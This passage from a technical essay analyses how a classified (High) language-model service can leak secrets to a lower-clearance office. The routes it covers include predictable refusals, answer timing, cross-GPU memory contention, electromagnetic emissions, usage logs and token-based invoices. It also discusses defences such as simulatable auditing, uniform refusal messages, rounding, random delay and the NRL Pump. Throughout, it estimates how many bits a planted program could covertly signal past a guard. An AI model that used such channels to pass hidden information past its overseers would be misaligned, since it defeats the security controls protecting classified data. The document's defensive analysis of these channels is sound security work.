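Even at this small average rate, Low can learn a great deal from a single refusal, for example if the office has asked about the harbour every morning for a year and always received an answer before.

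### Refusals that the asker could have predicted

Database researchers faced the same problem in systems that answer questions about totals but keep individual values secret. A program called an auditor checks each new question and refuses to answer if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose somebody's value.

In *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov gives an example he credits to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest. If the numbers are 7, 6 and 2, the auditor can safely answer 7, because many other sets of three also fit. But if all three are 5, the answer would expose them, since three numbers no larger than 5 add up to 15 only if each is 5. The auditor therefore refuses to answer only in that case, so a user who is refused knows all three numbers.

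In a second example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent anyone from learning any of them to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two, and the auditor denies the request, which means that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the answer is 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the denial and the answer together reveal that the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

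*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) sets out a way to prevent this. An auditor is simulatable if it decides whether to answer using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already knows. The user could simulate the decision without access to the database, so the user learns nothing new about the data from a denial. In the first example, a simulatable auditor would never reveal the largest number once the user knew the sum, because the three numbers might be equal. It would refuse even when the numbers were 7, 6 and 2 and the answer was harmless.

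*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different method, in which the auditor works out everything each denial reveals and takes it into account when judging later questions. This is possible for questions about sums and maximums, but nobody can calculate exactly what a language model's refusal reveals.

The simulatable rule carries over to simple questions for a High model. Suppose the Low office is allowed to know how many of three harbours High is watching, but not which ones. It asks how many, and the answer is one. It then asks whether that harbour is either the northern or the eastern one. A "yes" would leave two candidates, but a "no" would identify the southern harbour. If the model refuses only when the true answer is "no", the refusal also identifies the southern harbour. Under a simulatable rule, the software refuses whichever harbour it is, because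 one of the two possible answers would reveal which one is being watched.

By the same reasoning, the software should refuse to say whether Heron exists, and give the same refusal for every other programme name, including names Low made up.

Yes-or-no questions are easy to handle because software can check both possible answers. A question such as "What has changed at the harbour?" has far too many possible answers to check, so a practical rule has to be cruder.

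### Refusing by topic

Under one such rule, the software refuses all questions about certain topics, like informants or the existence of programmes, before it searches any High file. The decision then depends only on the question, so in principle Low could run the same software on its own network and get the same decisions.

This suggests testing any refusal rule by asking whether giving Low a copy of it would reveal a secret. If it would, the rule's refusals can reveal that secret too. A rule that refuses questions about any named programme passes this test. A rule that refuses questions containing the name of a real secret programme fails because its list of names is secret, even though the rule never opens a High report.

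The main objection to refusing every question on a closed topic is the loss of useful answers. Suppose 30 of the office's 200 daily questions fall under closed topics, but only two have answers that need protecting. Refusing all 30 reveals nothing about High files, whereas refusing only those two could leak up to 16 bits a day. But the office also loses 28 harmless answers, which it may have badly needed, since it presumably asks a High model only when its own files don't help.

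A topic rule also can't prevent every later refusal. The model may decline a question that passed the rule, or the guard may block the answer, and by then the decision can depend on High files. Closing more topics would make such refusals rarer but would also rule out useful answers.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Government agencies sometimes answer freedom-of-information requests by neither confirming nor denying that the records exist. The US term for this is a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine.

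*Glomarization FAQ*, an online essay about one person's policy on honesty, states the rule clearly. Its author refuses to answer any question with a possible answer that would need concealing if it were true, whether or not it is true. This is the same principle as simulatable auditing, applied to one question at a time. The author admits that the policy is hard to follow and that practicality often forces exceptions.

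Exceptions to a "neither confirm nor deny" policy can ruin its protection. Suppose one in 20 of the names that Low users ask about belongs to a real programme. If every query to High gets a "neither confirm nor deny" response, the chance that a given name is real stays at 5%. But if a helpful model answers "no such programme" for 95% of the names that aren't real, and "neither confirm nor deny" for all the others, a name that gets the second response has a 51% chance of being real.

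Software can be more consistent than a person if a fixed rule sends the reply. A language model told to send it would probably make mistakes sometimes, as GPT-4o did with the pass phrase.

### Cover stories

A cover story hides the fact that there is anything to refuse. Databases that hold data at several classification levels can store a cover story by polyinstantiation, keeping different values of the same entry for users with different clearances.

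Sandhu and Jajodia (1991), in *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets*, explain how the need for polyinstantiation can arise. A database lists the starship Enterprise, whose destination, Rigel, is secret, so unclassified users see a blank. One of them tries to enter Talos as the destination. If the database rejects the entry because a destination already exists, the user learns that there is a secret one. If it accepts the entry and overwrites Rigel, it destroys secret data. With polyinstantiation, the database keeps both values, so unclassified users see Talos and users with secret clearance also see Rigel.

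*Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, by Sandhu and Jajodia, describes the alternatives as giving up secrecy, accurate data or service. The SWORD project proposed giving up service, so that once a table contained a secret ship, nobody could add another ship to it. Sandhu and Jajodia argue that the refusal has to be set up beforehand, because once an unclassified user's entry arrives, it is too late to reject it securely.

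They had already proposed a way to do this. Before entering Rigel as the destination, the secret user logs in at the unclassified level and marks the destination as "restricted". The database then stops ordinary unclassified users from changing it. Those users can infer that the true destination is classified, but a trusted person has decided to let them know that much. A planted program can't signal with the mark unless it manipulates that person. However, if users mark only ships with secret destinations, the marks reveal which ships those are. Marking every ship would hide this, but then nobody could enter an ordinary unclassified destination.

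A High model could use cover stories in a similar way if its operator gave it a separate set of files for Low's questions, with the cover stories already in place. The model would never read the truth when answering Low, so neither its refusals nor the length of its answers could depend on the truth. But the office would gain little from asking a High model that had read only what Low was allowed to see. If the model instead read the true files and was told to repeat the cover story, all the leaks through length, delay and avoidance would return.

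Cover stories also deceive the organisation's own users. The people in the Low office are colleagues or allies, and they may send a ship to a mined harbour if they believe a cover story that it is open. Once they discover one false answer, they have reason to doubt every other answer they have received from the system.

Sandhu and Jajodia (1990), in *Restricted Polyinstantiation or How to Close Signaling Channels Without Duplicity*, denied that polyinstantiation amounts to lying but accepted that people could badly misuse it. Their later design stores a false value only when a cleared user explicitly asks for one. Without this rule, a cleared user who finds two destinations can't tell whether one is a cover story or a mistake. *Cover Story Management* (2014) calls polyinstantiation ambiguous and proposes another way to represent cover stories.

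A database can return the same cover story, such as a false destination, for years. A language model would have to keep the story consistent across thousands of differently worded answers, and one slip could expose it. For a model that answers colleagues, an honest refusal under a predictable rule seems better, even though the model would answer fewer questions.

### One message for every "no"

If some refusals have to depend on High files, the operator can at least have the software replace every refusal, error and block notice with the same sentence, such as "No answer can be released." That sentence is true whatever the cause, whereas "We have no information" would sometimes be false. Low could then distinguish two outcomes instead of five, which would cut the most a planted program could leak from 464 bits a day to 200.

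The identical messages also need identical delays. Otherwise an instant refusal points to an access or topic rule, one after exactly 60 seconds to a timeout, and one after ten minutes to a human reviewer. The operator could hold every refusal for an hour, or longer if reviewers need more time. This is less disruptive than delaying real answers, though users wait longer to rephrase a question. They also can't tell a forbidden question from a broken server, so staff on the High side need a record of the real reason for each refusal.

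Sending nothing is no safer. If answers normally arrive within a minute, Low will soon recognise a missing one as a refusal, and a missed release on a fixed schedule would be just as noticeable.

The guard could also delay notices of blocked messages until the next morning. This would hide how long the reviewer took and give auditors a day to notice suspicious questions before Low saw the results. Reporting only a daily total wouldn't hide much more, because Low knows which of its questions are still unanswered.

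Delaying results doesn't reduce how much the refusals eventually reveal. Suppose the informant is one of the 1,000 people on the Low office's list, and the guard blocks any answer that covers the informant. Even if each result arrives a day late, the office can identify the informant the next day by sending ten questions at once, each about a different group of names. It can choose the groups in advance so that each person belongs to a different combination of them. Halving the list one question at a time would take ten days.

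## Hardware load, usage counts and log records

Holding every refusal for an hour can hide its cause from the Low office. But someone running a program on the same server, or a clerk at the supplier who receives the usage log, may still infer the cause without seeing any message the guard releases.

### Competing for memory

Contention is the slowdown that occurs when two programs need the same part of a computer at once and one has to wait. Whoever runs one program can learn something about the other from the delays. A server with several graphics processors (GPUs) can give each customer a separate one with its own memory. But the GPUs also use the server's main memory and may all reach it through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes. When one customer's GPU writes heavily to main memory, another customer's reads slow down.

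Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used this effect to monitor a language model from another GPU. Their program had no special privileges, sent the model nothing and timed only reads of its own memory. In a controlled test, a read took 845 nanoseconds when the neighbouring GPU was idle and about 336 nanoseconds longer when it was writing. The slowdown depended mainly on how many different pages (small blocks of memory) the neighbouring GPU wrote to. Writing repeatedly to one small region at the same speed caused no clear slowdown.

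A model that is too large for its GPU keeps part of its data in main memory and writes there while it generates an answer. The slowdown therefore lasts about as long as the answer takes to generate, which reveals the answer's length. Song and colleagues calibrated their method on one run of a model and tested it on fresh runs. The method ranked the answers by length with a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and did nearly as well with five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

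The researchers had fixed the lengths of those answers in advance. When a model could stop by itself, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The figures also leave out runs in which the program couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began, which happened in three of nine fresh runs with the larger models. On most models, a crude measure of GPU load sorted answers into short, medium and long just as well, so a data centre operator who can already see that measure doesn't need to time memory reads.

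The attack could not separate answers less than about a second apart, so it would work poorly against a busy service. The example office sends one question every 144 seconds on average. If the office had an engine to itself, another customer on the same server could easily tell its answers apart.

Refusals were harder to detect. The attack can find them only if they are shorter than ordinary answers. With the smallest model, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on refusals and on answers) was 0.955, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a model of 14 billion parameters, it scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs and failed in a third. It found no signal with Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden questions at full length.

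Even an accuracy of 0.955 would produce many false alarms if refusals were rare. If the model refuses 1% of questions and the attack is equally accurate on refusals and answers, only about 18% of the responses the attack flags as refusals will be refusals.

A deliberate sender can leak much more information. Two cooperating programs on separate GPUs passed 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes 13 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for a planted program that signals through the timing and length of the office's answers.

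The attack did no better than guessing against vLLM combined with LMCache, an add-on that keeps the engine's stored results in main memory, even with 48 requests running at once. Song and colleagues think it probably failed because this software writes in short bursts, while the models that leaked wrote steadily. They ran the two tests on different machines, though, so they don't treat the explanation as proven. Artificial traffic on one machine produced no measurable leak when it averaged less than about two gigabytes per second.

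The servers most at risk therefore run a model too large for their GPUs, perhaps because a remote base has room for only one small machine. The attacker also needs to run a program on the same server. In an accredited classified data centre, only a cleared customer could normally do that, so the more realistic danger is a leak between two High projects whose staff aren't allowed to see each other's work.

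Song and colleagues tested two defences. The first puts customers who distrust each other on different memory controllers, which cut the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 but restricts where the operator can place each job. The second, footprint flattening, pads memory activity by having the program constantly write to a region of fixed size, whatever else it is doing. With a region of 256 megabytes, the balanced accuracy of even an attacker who retrained against the defence fell from 0.96 to 0.47, no better than guessing. In that test, the defence hid how much memory the program used. To hide the length of an answer, the dummy writes would presumably have to continue after the answer ended. Song and colleagues did not measure how much this would slow a real service.

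### Slices of one chip

Some operators divide a single GPU among customers. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a slice with its own processing units and memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that on the GH200, a chip that combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, the slices still share a set of counters and the driver software. The counters record how often the GPU reads each region of the ordinary processor's memory, and the driver moves heavily used memory pages closer to the GPU. A customer can time these moves and notice when another customer's work delays them.

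The researchers used the delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, and were right about 94% of the time. They also estimated the number of tokens in a request and its answer with an average error of 4.6, but they tested this with only 20 prompts, one small model and one request at a time. When they trained the model-identifying program on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to 72%.

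A deliberate sender could use the counters to pass about 8,500 bits per second from one slice to another, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. That is 85 times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other don't share its NVLink connections. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. The leak's coarseness may reassure a chat company, but it doesn't prevent a deliberate sender from reaching the rate above. An operator who has to keep two projects apart would do better to give each its own machine.

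### Signals through the air

Electronic circuits also give off radio waves that change with the work they are doing. An eavesdropper can pick these up without running a program on the machine, but usually has to be close to it.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026), the researchers held a probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, directly beneath its processor. The computer was running a small Llama model. From the computer's emissions, they identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 medical and other private words the model had just written. They could also recover the general meaning of some prompts.

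Words missing from the training recordings were much harder to identify. The right token was among the top 100 guesses, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, in 67% of cases. The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers had about 2,400 recordings of each word, fixed the processor's speed, and used a signal from the computer itself to align the recordings. Ordinary prose on a large server would be a far harder target. The result matters more for a small device in the field, which someone could borrow or tamper with.

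*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recovered a model's structure (the number, type and settings of its layers) from the emissions of five consumer GPUs. The method worked from up to six metres away, using an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack. The paper's headline accuracy for identifying layers is 97.6%. Popular Science reports 86.7% at five metres and about 96% through glass, wood and concrete.

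The attack doesn't recover what users write or the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model's structure is more likely to be its supplier's secret than High's. Still, an antenna that can follow a model layer by layer can presumably also detect when the model is running and when it is idle. *Kraken* (Horvath, 2026) reports an exploratory test that detected a GPU's emissions from one metre away, through glass, while it ran language models, and examined whether the emissions revealed settings and weights. A guarded perimeter more than six metres from the machines would stop both attacks at the distances tested, and a hall of several hundred GPUs working at once would probably be harder to read than a single desktop computer.

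### What the service writes down

If a model's operator shares its records, the recipient can learn when the model is busy without using an antenna. Services that run models normally log every request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommends recording the model's name, an identifier for the response and the reason the model stopped writing. OpenTelemetry also has fields for the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, the number read from or written to a cache, and the name of any tool an AI agent used.

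The service usually logs the user's identity and the start and end times of each request. Software that searches High files may log which documents it fetched, and a guard may keep a copy of every answer it blocks.

| Entry in the log | What a Low reader could infer |
|---|---|
| Start and end times | How long the work took, even if the guard held the answer until later |
| Tokens in the prompt | How much High material the software added to the question |
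| Tokens in the answer | Its true length, without the padding |
| Tokens read from the cache | Whether somebody had recently used the same text |
| Stop reason | Whether the model finished or ran out of room |
| User, team, tool and document names | Who is interested in what |
| Text of blocked answers | The secret itself |

A log that reaches Low can therefore undo most of the defences on the answer path. Even if the operator pads every answer to 800 tokens and sends the same sentence for every refusal, a log entry showing a 12-token answer to a 9,000-token prompt reveals what both measures were meant to hide.

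These records also tend to leave the domain where they were created. A monitoring centre that watches many networks for intruders may receive them on a lower-security network. When a server crashes, the supplier's support desk asks for the log. The finance office needs token counts to check the invoice, and planners need them to decide how many processors to buy. If the records go through a guard, it may let them through because they are only a table of numbers with no forbidden words.

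### A crisis on the invoice

Suppose analysts on a High network use an average of 40 million tokens per working day, with a standard deviation of 3 million. The supplier charges by the token, so High sends it a total every evening. One Tuesday, the total is 70 million, ten standard deviations above the average. High hasn't released any reports about the cause, and may not for days, but anyone who handles the supplier's accounts can tell that something serious has happened.

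More detailed records would narrow down the possible explanations for the surge. Hourly counts might show that it began at three in the morning. If prompt tokens rose much more than answer tokens, the analysts were probably giving the model long documents to read. If most of the prompt tokens came from the cache, many analysts were probably reading the same documents.

A breakdown by team can also reveal a smaller crisis that would not show in the total. Suppose the ten analysts who follow one country normally use 2 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 million, and their use doubles. The network's total rises by 2 million, which is well within its normal variation, but the team's own line on the invoice rises by five standard deviations.

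OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI Metrics* recommends recording token usage whenever the count is readily available, so monitoring software that follows the standard may produce a daily token total even if nobody decided that Low should have one.

### Keeping the records on High

The safest rule is to classify a log as highly as the data it describes. There seems to be no public guidance on AI usage records at a classified boundary, but general guidance on gateways supports this rule. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), a gateway takes on the highest classification of the domains it connects, and administrators from the higher domain, or from a third party that both sides accept, should manage any shared parts. The directorate also calls for central logs of the traffic that a gateway lets through and of attempts to leave it. Its logging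 rules don't specify which domain should hold these logs, but if the gateway counts as High, its logs should too.

Copying a log to a disk and handing it over doesn't avoid the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) cover manual transfers as well as gateways, and warn about nationally restricted data reaching unsuitable foreign systems, which could easily include a supplier's overseas support desk. In Britain, UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre's principles for cross-domain systems include audit and protection against unauthorised export. Sending a log to another domain involves both.

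A monitoring centre can still monitor both networks if it is on the High side and Low sends its records up. The Australian Signals Directorate calls for data diodes to control one-way gateways, and requires a high-assurance evaluation for any diode that connects a Secret or Top Secret network to another network. A diode can't return an acknowledgement, so Low can't confirm that a record arrived. If Low numbers its records, High can at least detect missing ones.

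The supplier and the finance office still need some figures, so High can give them rough totals at fixed times. In the example, 20 ordinary working days come to about 800 million tokens. If the days vary independently, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about 13 million, so the extra 30 million from that Tuesday would still stand out slightly in an exact monthly figure. Rounding to the nearest 100 million gives 800 million with or without the crisis.

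Rounding, like size classes, fails to hide a change near a boundary. If the usual total were 840 million, the same crisis would move the published figure from 800 to 900 million. A two-week crisis would change the published figure regardless, but only at the end of the month, when the crisis might no longer be secret.

The rounding also limits how much a planted program can leak by using extra tokens on purpose. If the network can process at most 80 million tokens a day, an exact daily total can carry up to 26 bits, or about 525 bits over 20 working days. A monthly total rounded to 100 million has 17 possible values and carries at most 4.1 bits. The program couldn't reach 525 bits in practice, because it doesn't control how much everyone else uses the model.

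A flat charge removes the need for a count. High rents enough processors for 80 million tokens a day and pays the same every month. This goes further than the restricted bill Lampson had in mind. On an ordinary day, half that capacity is idle. If a crisis needs more than 80 million, High has to choose between accepting slower answers and placing an urgent order, from which the supplier could learn much the same as it would have from a usage-based invoice. High can avoid some of these orders by buying extra capacity in large amounts once a year, whether or not it expects to need it.

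Support is harder because an engineer often needs the details of a fault to repair it. Cleared engineers can work on the High network, as OpenAI's cleared staff are supposed to do under its agreement with the War Department. Otherwise, High can report the fault to the supplier with a code from a short fixed list. With 64 possible codes, each report carries at most six bits, plus whatever its timing reveals. The supplier can then try to reproduce the fault on its own machines with harmless text of a similar length.

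None of these measures hides the load from someone who can measure the machines directly. The landlord of a leased data centre can read the power meter, which will probably show a higher reading on a day when High uses 70 million tokens instead of 40 million. To hide the load, High would have to keep the processors busy with dummy work, or place the whole machine, including its power supply, behind a boundary that it controls.

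### What auditors lose

Security staff have good reasons to want detailed logs. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* explains that the US evaluation criteria of the 1980s required users' actions to be open to scrutiny in all but the lowest classes of secure system. A later US defence rule for classified systems, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *ECAR 3*, went further by requiring records that include denied access, the times at which access began and ended, and any data needed to audit the possible use of covert channels. An auditor needs the exact delays to catch a program that signals by delaying answers, but the operator is trying to keep those delays from Low.

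Samples are a poor substitute for the complete record. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators of cross-domain solutions to check a sample of transfer events against their policies at least every three months. That should reveal a badly configured guard, but probably not the planted program that signals by choosing which two questions to refuse each day. A random sample of 300 answers from the quarter would very likely include some of those refusals, but each would look ordinary on its own. The auditor would need all the answers in sequence to see a pattern, and even that might not be enough if the program encoded its signals well.

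Keeping the full log on High and giving Low only rough totals preserves the evidence, but fewer auditors can read it because they need clearance. The log also becomes a valuable target, since it shows what every analyst has been asking about. The operator can limit the damage from a breach by storing names separately from times and counts, and by deleting old entries once the auditors have finished with them.

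Defenders on the Low side are worse off. If they suspect an intruder on their network is sending questions to the High model, they can check their own records of what the network sent and received, but they can't see which High files the questions reached. A High analyst who finds this out from the full log still needs permission to tell them.

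## Random delay

If a secret changes how long an answer takes, the gateway can hold every answer for an extra random time. Low then can't tell whether a long wait came from the secret or from the gateway. This can work well for a single answer, but over many answers the random delays average out and the difference caused by the secret reappears.

### How many answers Low needs

Suppose an answer takes d seconds longer when High has a file on a certain subject. The gateway adds a fresh random delay with standard deviation s to each answer. If Low averages n waits, the random part of the average has a standard deviation of only s/√n, because long and short delays partly offset each other.

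Low compares its average with the point halfway between the two values it would expect with and without the file. It guesses wrong only if the noise has moved the average past that point, a distance of d/2. Averages of many delays roughly follow a normal distribution, so each kind of error happens 5% of the time when

d/2 = 1.645 × s/√n

which gives

n = (3.29 × s/d)²

| Noise (s) | Answers needed | Time at one a day | Time at 200 a day |
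|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to d | 11 | 11 days | 26 minutes |
| 3 times d | 98 | 5 months | 4 hours |
| 10 times d | about 1,080 | over 4 years | 5 to 6 days |
| 30 times d | about 9,740 | 39 years | 10 weeks |

The times count only working days. The last column applies when the secret affects every answer, for example when a crisis slows the whole High network. The Low office can then use its ordinary questions as samples, without asking anything suspicious. It needs to know what waits to expect, which it can learn on days when it knows High is quiet.

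Ten times as much noise means Low needs 100 times as many answers. But a gateway can only delay answers, so more noise also means longer waits. With exponentially distributed delays, the average delay equals the standard deviation. To hide the 28-second difference on the harbour morning behind noise with a standard deviation ten times as large, the gateway would have to hold answers for an average of 280 seconds, or nearly five minutes.

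Low can also use a method that needs far fewer answers than averaging. Suppose the harbour answer takes exactly two seconds when High has no reports on the harbour and exactly 30 when it does. With the exponential delay, about 9.5% of the two-second answers arrive within 30 seconds, and each of these proves that High has no reports. If High has no reports, the chance that 30 answers in a row all take longer than 30 seconds is only 5%. Low therefore needs about 30 answers instead of 1,080, or six weeks of mornings instead of four years. Ordinary variation in the model's speed would make the 30-second limit less exact and the method harder to use.

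### Noise that several answers share

The formula uses the number of independent draws of the noise. If the gateway draws one delay each morning and applies it to every answer that day, 200 answers give Low only one independent measurement of the average wait. But Low can then send two questions together, one about the harbour and one about a subject with no secrets. Both answers carry the same added delay, so subtracting one wait from the other cancels it and leaves the difference between the original waits.

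The gateway could instead reuse one delay for each question. But as with reused padding, this would reveal a change in the secret, because the wait would jump by exactly d when new reports arrived.

An observer who gets only one answer has a much harder task. Suppose two equally likely possibilities differ in timing by d, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of d. Low's best guess is then right 69% of the time. With ten times as much noise, it is right 52% of the time.

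The gateway has to generate the random delays itself. If the High software chose them, a planted program could use them to signal to Low. The gateway also has to keep the delays secret, because Low could subtract any it found in a log.

### Blurring the clock

Random delay can also make the observer's clock less precise. In 1991 Wei-Ming Hu described a set of techniques called fuzzy time, which Digital Equipment Corporation built into its VAX security kernel. The kernel let separate virtual machines share one computer, and its designers aimed for A1, the Orange Book's highest rating.

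The main worry was the bus, the path that several processors shared to reach memory. When a High program used the bus heavily, a Low program's memory requests slowed down. According to Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, a planted program could use this slowdown to send more than 1,000 bits per second.

To read such a signal, the Low program needs a clock to time its requests. The kernel therefore held back every event that could serve as one, such as timer signals, finished disk operations and incoming data, until the next tick of a fuzzy clock. These ticks came at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds, which limited Low to about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. Each processor had its own fuzzy clock, so the High program couldn't tell when Low's next reading would begin.

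Hu put the remaining leak at less than ten bits per second. Hu and a colleague told Gray that the team had written a sending program and a receiving program and measured how fast data passed between them. The channel can therefore carry at least the measured rate, but better programs might achieve a higher one. Gray tried to calculate the true capacity and couldn't, partly because a sender has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns to choose from in a tenth of a second.

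Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy time system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second with the same 20-millisecond average. Trostle's suggested remedies include redesigning the scheduler, so this may not be the channel that Hu's team tested. Even at ten bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in 26 seconds.

Fuzzy time took up about 5 to 6% of processor time on benchmarks. Gray pointed out that nobody had reported its effect on response times, although each disk request had to wait for one tick on the way out and another on the way back. Programs also lost access to an accurate clock, which rules fuzzy time out for many real-time uses. The kernel needed more than 1,400 random bits per second, and its designers accepted a weaker random number generator to produce them fast enough. An attacker who could predict the ticks, or work them out afterwards, could undo much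 of the protection.

Gray's alternative was to suppress the signal at random moments. A random bit, drawn a hundred times a second, determines whether the processors compete for the bus or take fixed turns, and nothing leaks while they take turns. The channel's capacity is almost proportional to the share of time spent competing, and ranges from nearly 700 bits per second down to zero. But during fixed turns, a busy processor can't use the turns that others leave idle. The method also needs special hardware and protects only the bus.

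A gateway could release nine answers in ten, chosen at random, exactly a minute after the question and send the rest as soon as they were ready. This would cut the average leak by roughly 90%. But if Low asked the same question 29 times, it would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer with its true delay.

Fuzzy time only works against programs that have to rely on the machine for the time, so it doesn't help against an office that has its own clock. It could help in the shared-hardware arrangement, where another customer's program times its own memory reads, if that program can't build its own clock.

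### The Pump

Even a message with no content can leak information through its timing. When a Low system sends data up to High, it needs an acknowledgement, a short reply confirming receipt, to determine whether to resend the data or delete its own copy. A program planted on High can signal to Low by varying when these replies leave.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a device to limit this leak. They worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and their Pump sits between the two systems:

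1. Low sends a message to the Pump and waits for an acknowledgement.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer with room for n messages.
3. The Pump passes each message to High and deletes it once High acknowledges it. It also keeps a moving average of High's last m response times.
4. The Pump acknowledges Low's message after a random delay, which it chooses so that Low's average wait roughly matches the moving average.

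The acknowledgement confirms to Low that the Pump has stored the message, but does not reveal when High received it. If a crash destroys an acknowledgement, Low resends the message, and the Pump uses the message's number to avoid storing it twice.

The moving average keeps the buffer from filling. If the Pump acknowledged messages faster than High could take them, the buffer would eventually fill, and each new message would have to wait until High removed an old one. High could then control Low's waits directly. If the Pump were always slower than High, both systems would waste time waiting.

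Kang and Moskowitz wanted random delays with no upper limit. If the delays were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, High could hold a message for longer than the maximum, and Low would know that the extra wait was a signal. Kang and Moskowitz chose the exponential distribution, one of many with no upper limit, because it makes the channel's capacity relatively easy to analyse.

### How much the Pump leaks

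Let t be the fixed time an acknowledgement takes when the buffer has room and the Pump adds no delay. Kang and Moskowitz calculated that without the moving average and the random delay, a planted program could send at most 1/t bits per second. With both in place, they put the worst case at

1/(n × t)

provided that the moving average covers at least as many messages as the buffer holds. If t is ten milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 100 bits per second to one.

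To send a clear signal, High has to fill the buffer by responding slowly. But slow responses raise the moving average, which slows all of Low's later acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz therefore estimate that each clear signal takes at least as long as m fast acknowledgements.

High could instead leave the buffer alone and signal by changing the moving average. If it doubled the average delay, Low would need about 23 independent acknowledgements to detect the change with 5% error each way. Detecting a 10% change would take about 1,200. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse this strategy, and wrote only that "we feel" the limit still holds.

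Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, in *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, criticised the limit because it rests on the three strategies that Kang and Moskowitz considered, and others might be faster. They also built their own Pump, with a deliberately short moving average of 30 packets. The signal was still plain in the acknowledgement times when each covert bit took about 100 packets. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), including Kang and Moskowitz, later derived an upper limit on the Pump's capacity in certain situations.

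Kang and Moskowitz said that the Pump barely slows honest users. Ogurtsov and colleagues found that it moved 10 to 12% less data than a simple gateway that stores and forwards messages. A planted program was slowing High down in both tests, so this doesn't contradict the claim about honest users.

An operator can reduce the leak further by giving up more speed. Kang and Moskowitz suggested, for example, doubling the average delay when the buffer is 80% full and tripling it at 90%. A larger buffer also lowers the limit, but it needs a longer moving average, which makes the Pump slower to adjust when High slows down for innocent reasons.

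Ogurtsov and colleagues proposed the Quantized Pump, a version with a known capacity and no need for noise. Every T seconds, the High side sends the Low side one bit telling it to speed up or slow down by a fixed step. If the two sides share nothing else, the channel carries exactly 1/T bits per second. When T is ten seconds, the rate is 0.1 bits per second, which is the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. At that setting, with a maximum input of 100 kilobytes per second and steps of ten kilobytes per second, the buffer never needs more than 5.5 megabytes.

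In *A network pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Lee (1996) extended the design to networks, where it also has to share capacity fairly and withstand denial-of-service attacks. The Navy later accredited and deployed a network version.

### Receipts for questions to a High model

A Low office that sends a question to a High model also wants confirmation that it arrived. At 200 questions a day, the gateway hardly needs a Pump to provide this. If each question takes two kilobytes, a working week's backlog is two megabytes, so the buffer never has to fill. The gateway can confirm each question as soon as it has stored it, whatever the model is doing.

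Copying the full Pump would add a leak, because its moving average follows High's speed even when the buffer is nearly empty. If a crisis doubled the model's average response time, the Low office could detect the change from about 23 receipts once the moving average had caught up. Collecting that many would take 55 minutes at the office's usual rate. It would learn nothing about the crisis from plain receipts.

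The receipt should therefore confirm only that the gateway has stored the question. If the gateway waited to send it until the model began reading, the receipt's timing would reveal how long the queue was. The Pump becomes more useful when automated systems on Low send questions faster than the model can answer them, because buffer space is limited.

Network software also sends its own acknowledgements, beneath any receipt the user sees. In *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996) warned that High must not be able to affect acknowledgements at any layer. One of their prototypes controlled applications' replies, and the other controlled those of TCP, the standard protocol for reliable delivery. TCP also tells the sender how much more data it may send. Ogurtsov and colleagues found that basing this allowance on the exact number of bytes High has just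 accepted can open a new channel of up to 16 bits per packet at the gateway.

None of this protects the answer's timing. Although the Pump can acknowledge a question before High has processed it, the gateway has to wait for the model to write an answer before releasing it.

### Where noise is enough

Noise works best when the difference is small and Low gets few chances to measure it. Suppose a new High report about the harbour adds 1.4 seconds to an answer because the engine can't reuse its stored results. An exponential delay averaging 14 seconds would hide most of that difference. If the chance of a new report is 50%, Low's best guess from one answer about whether there is one will be right about 55% of the time. Asking again doesn't help much, because the first question has already refilled the cache. Low also can't combine measurements from different mornings, because each new report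 is a separate secret.

A short-lived secret also limits how much Low can collect. If a ship sails on Friday and the office asks about it once a day from Monday, the office gets at most five answers before the secret expires. With normally distributed noise three times the difference, five answers let it guess correctly about 65% of the time. With noise ten times the difference, it guesses correctly about 54% of the time.

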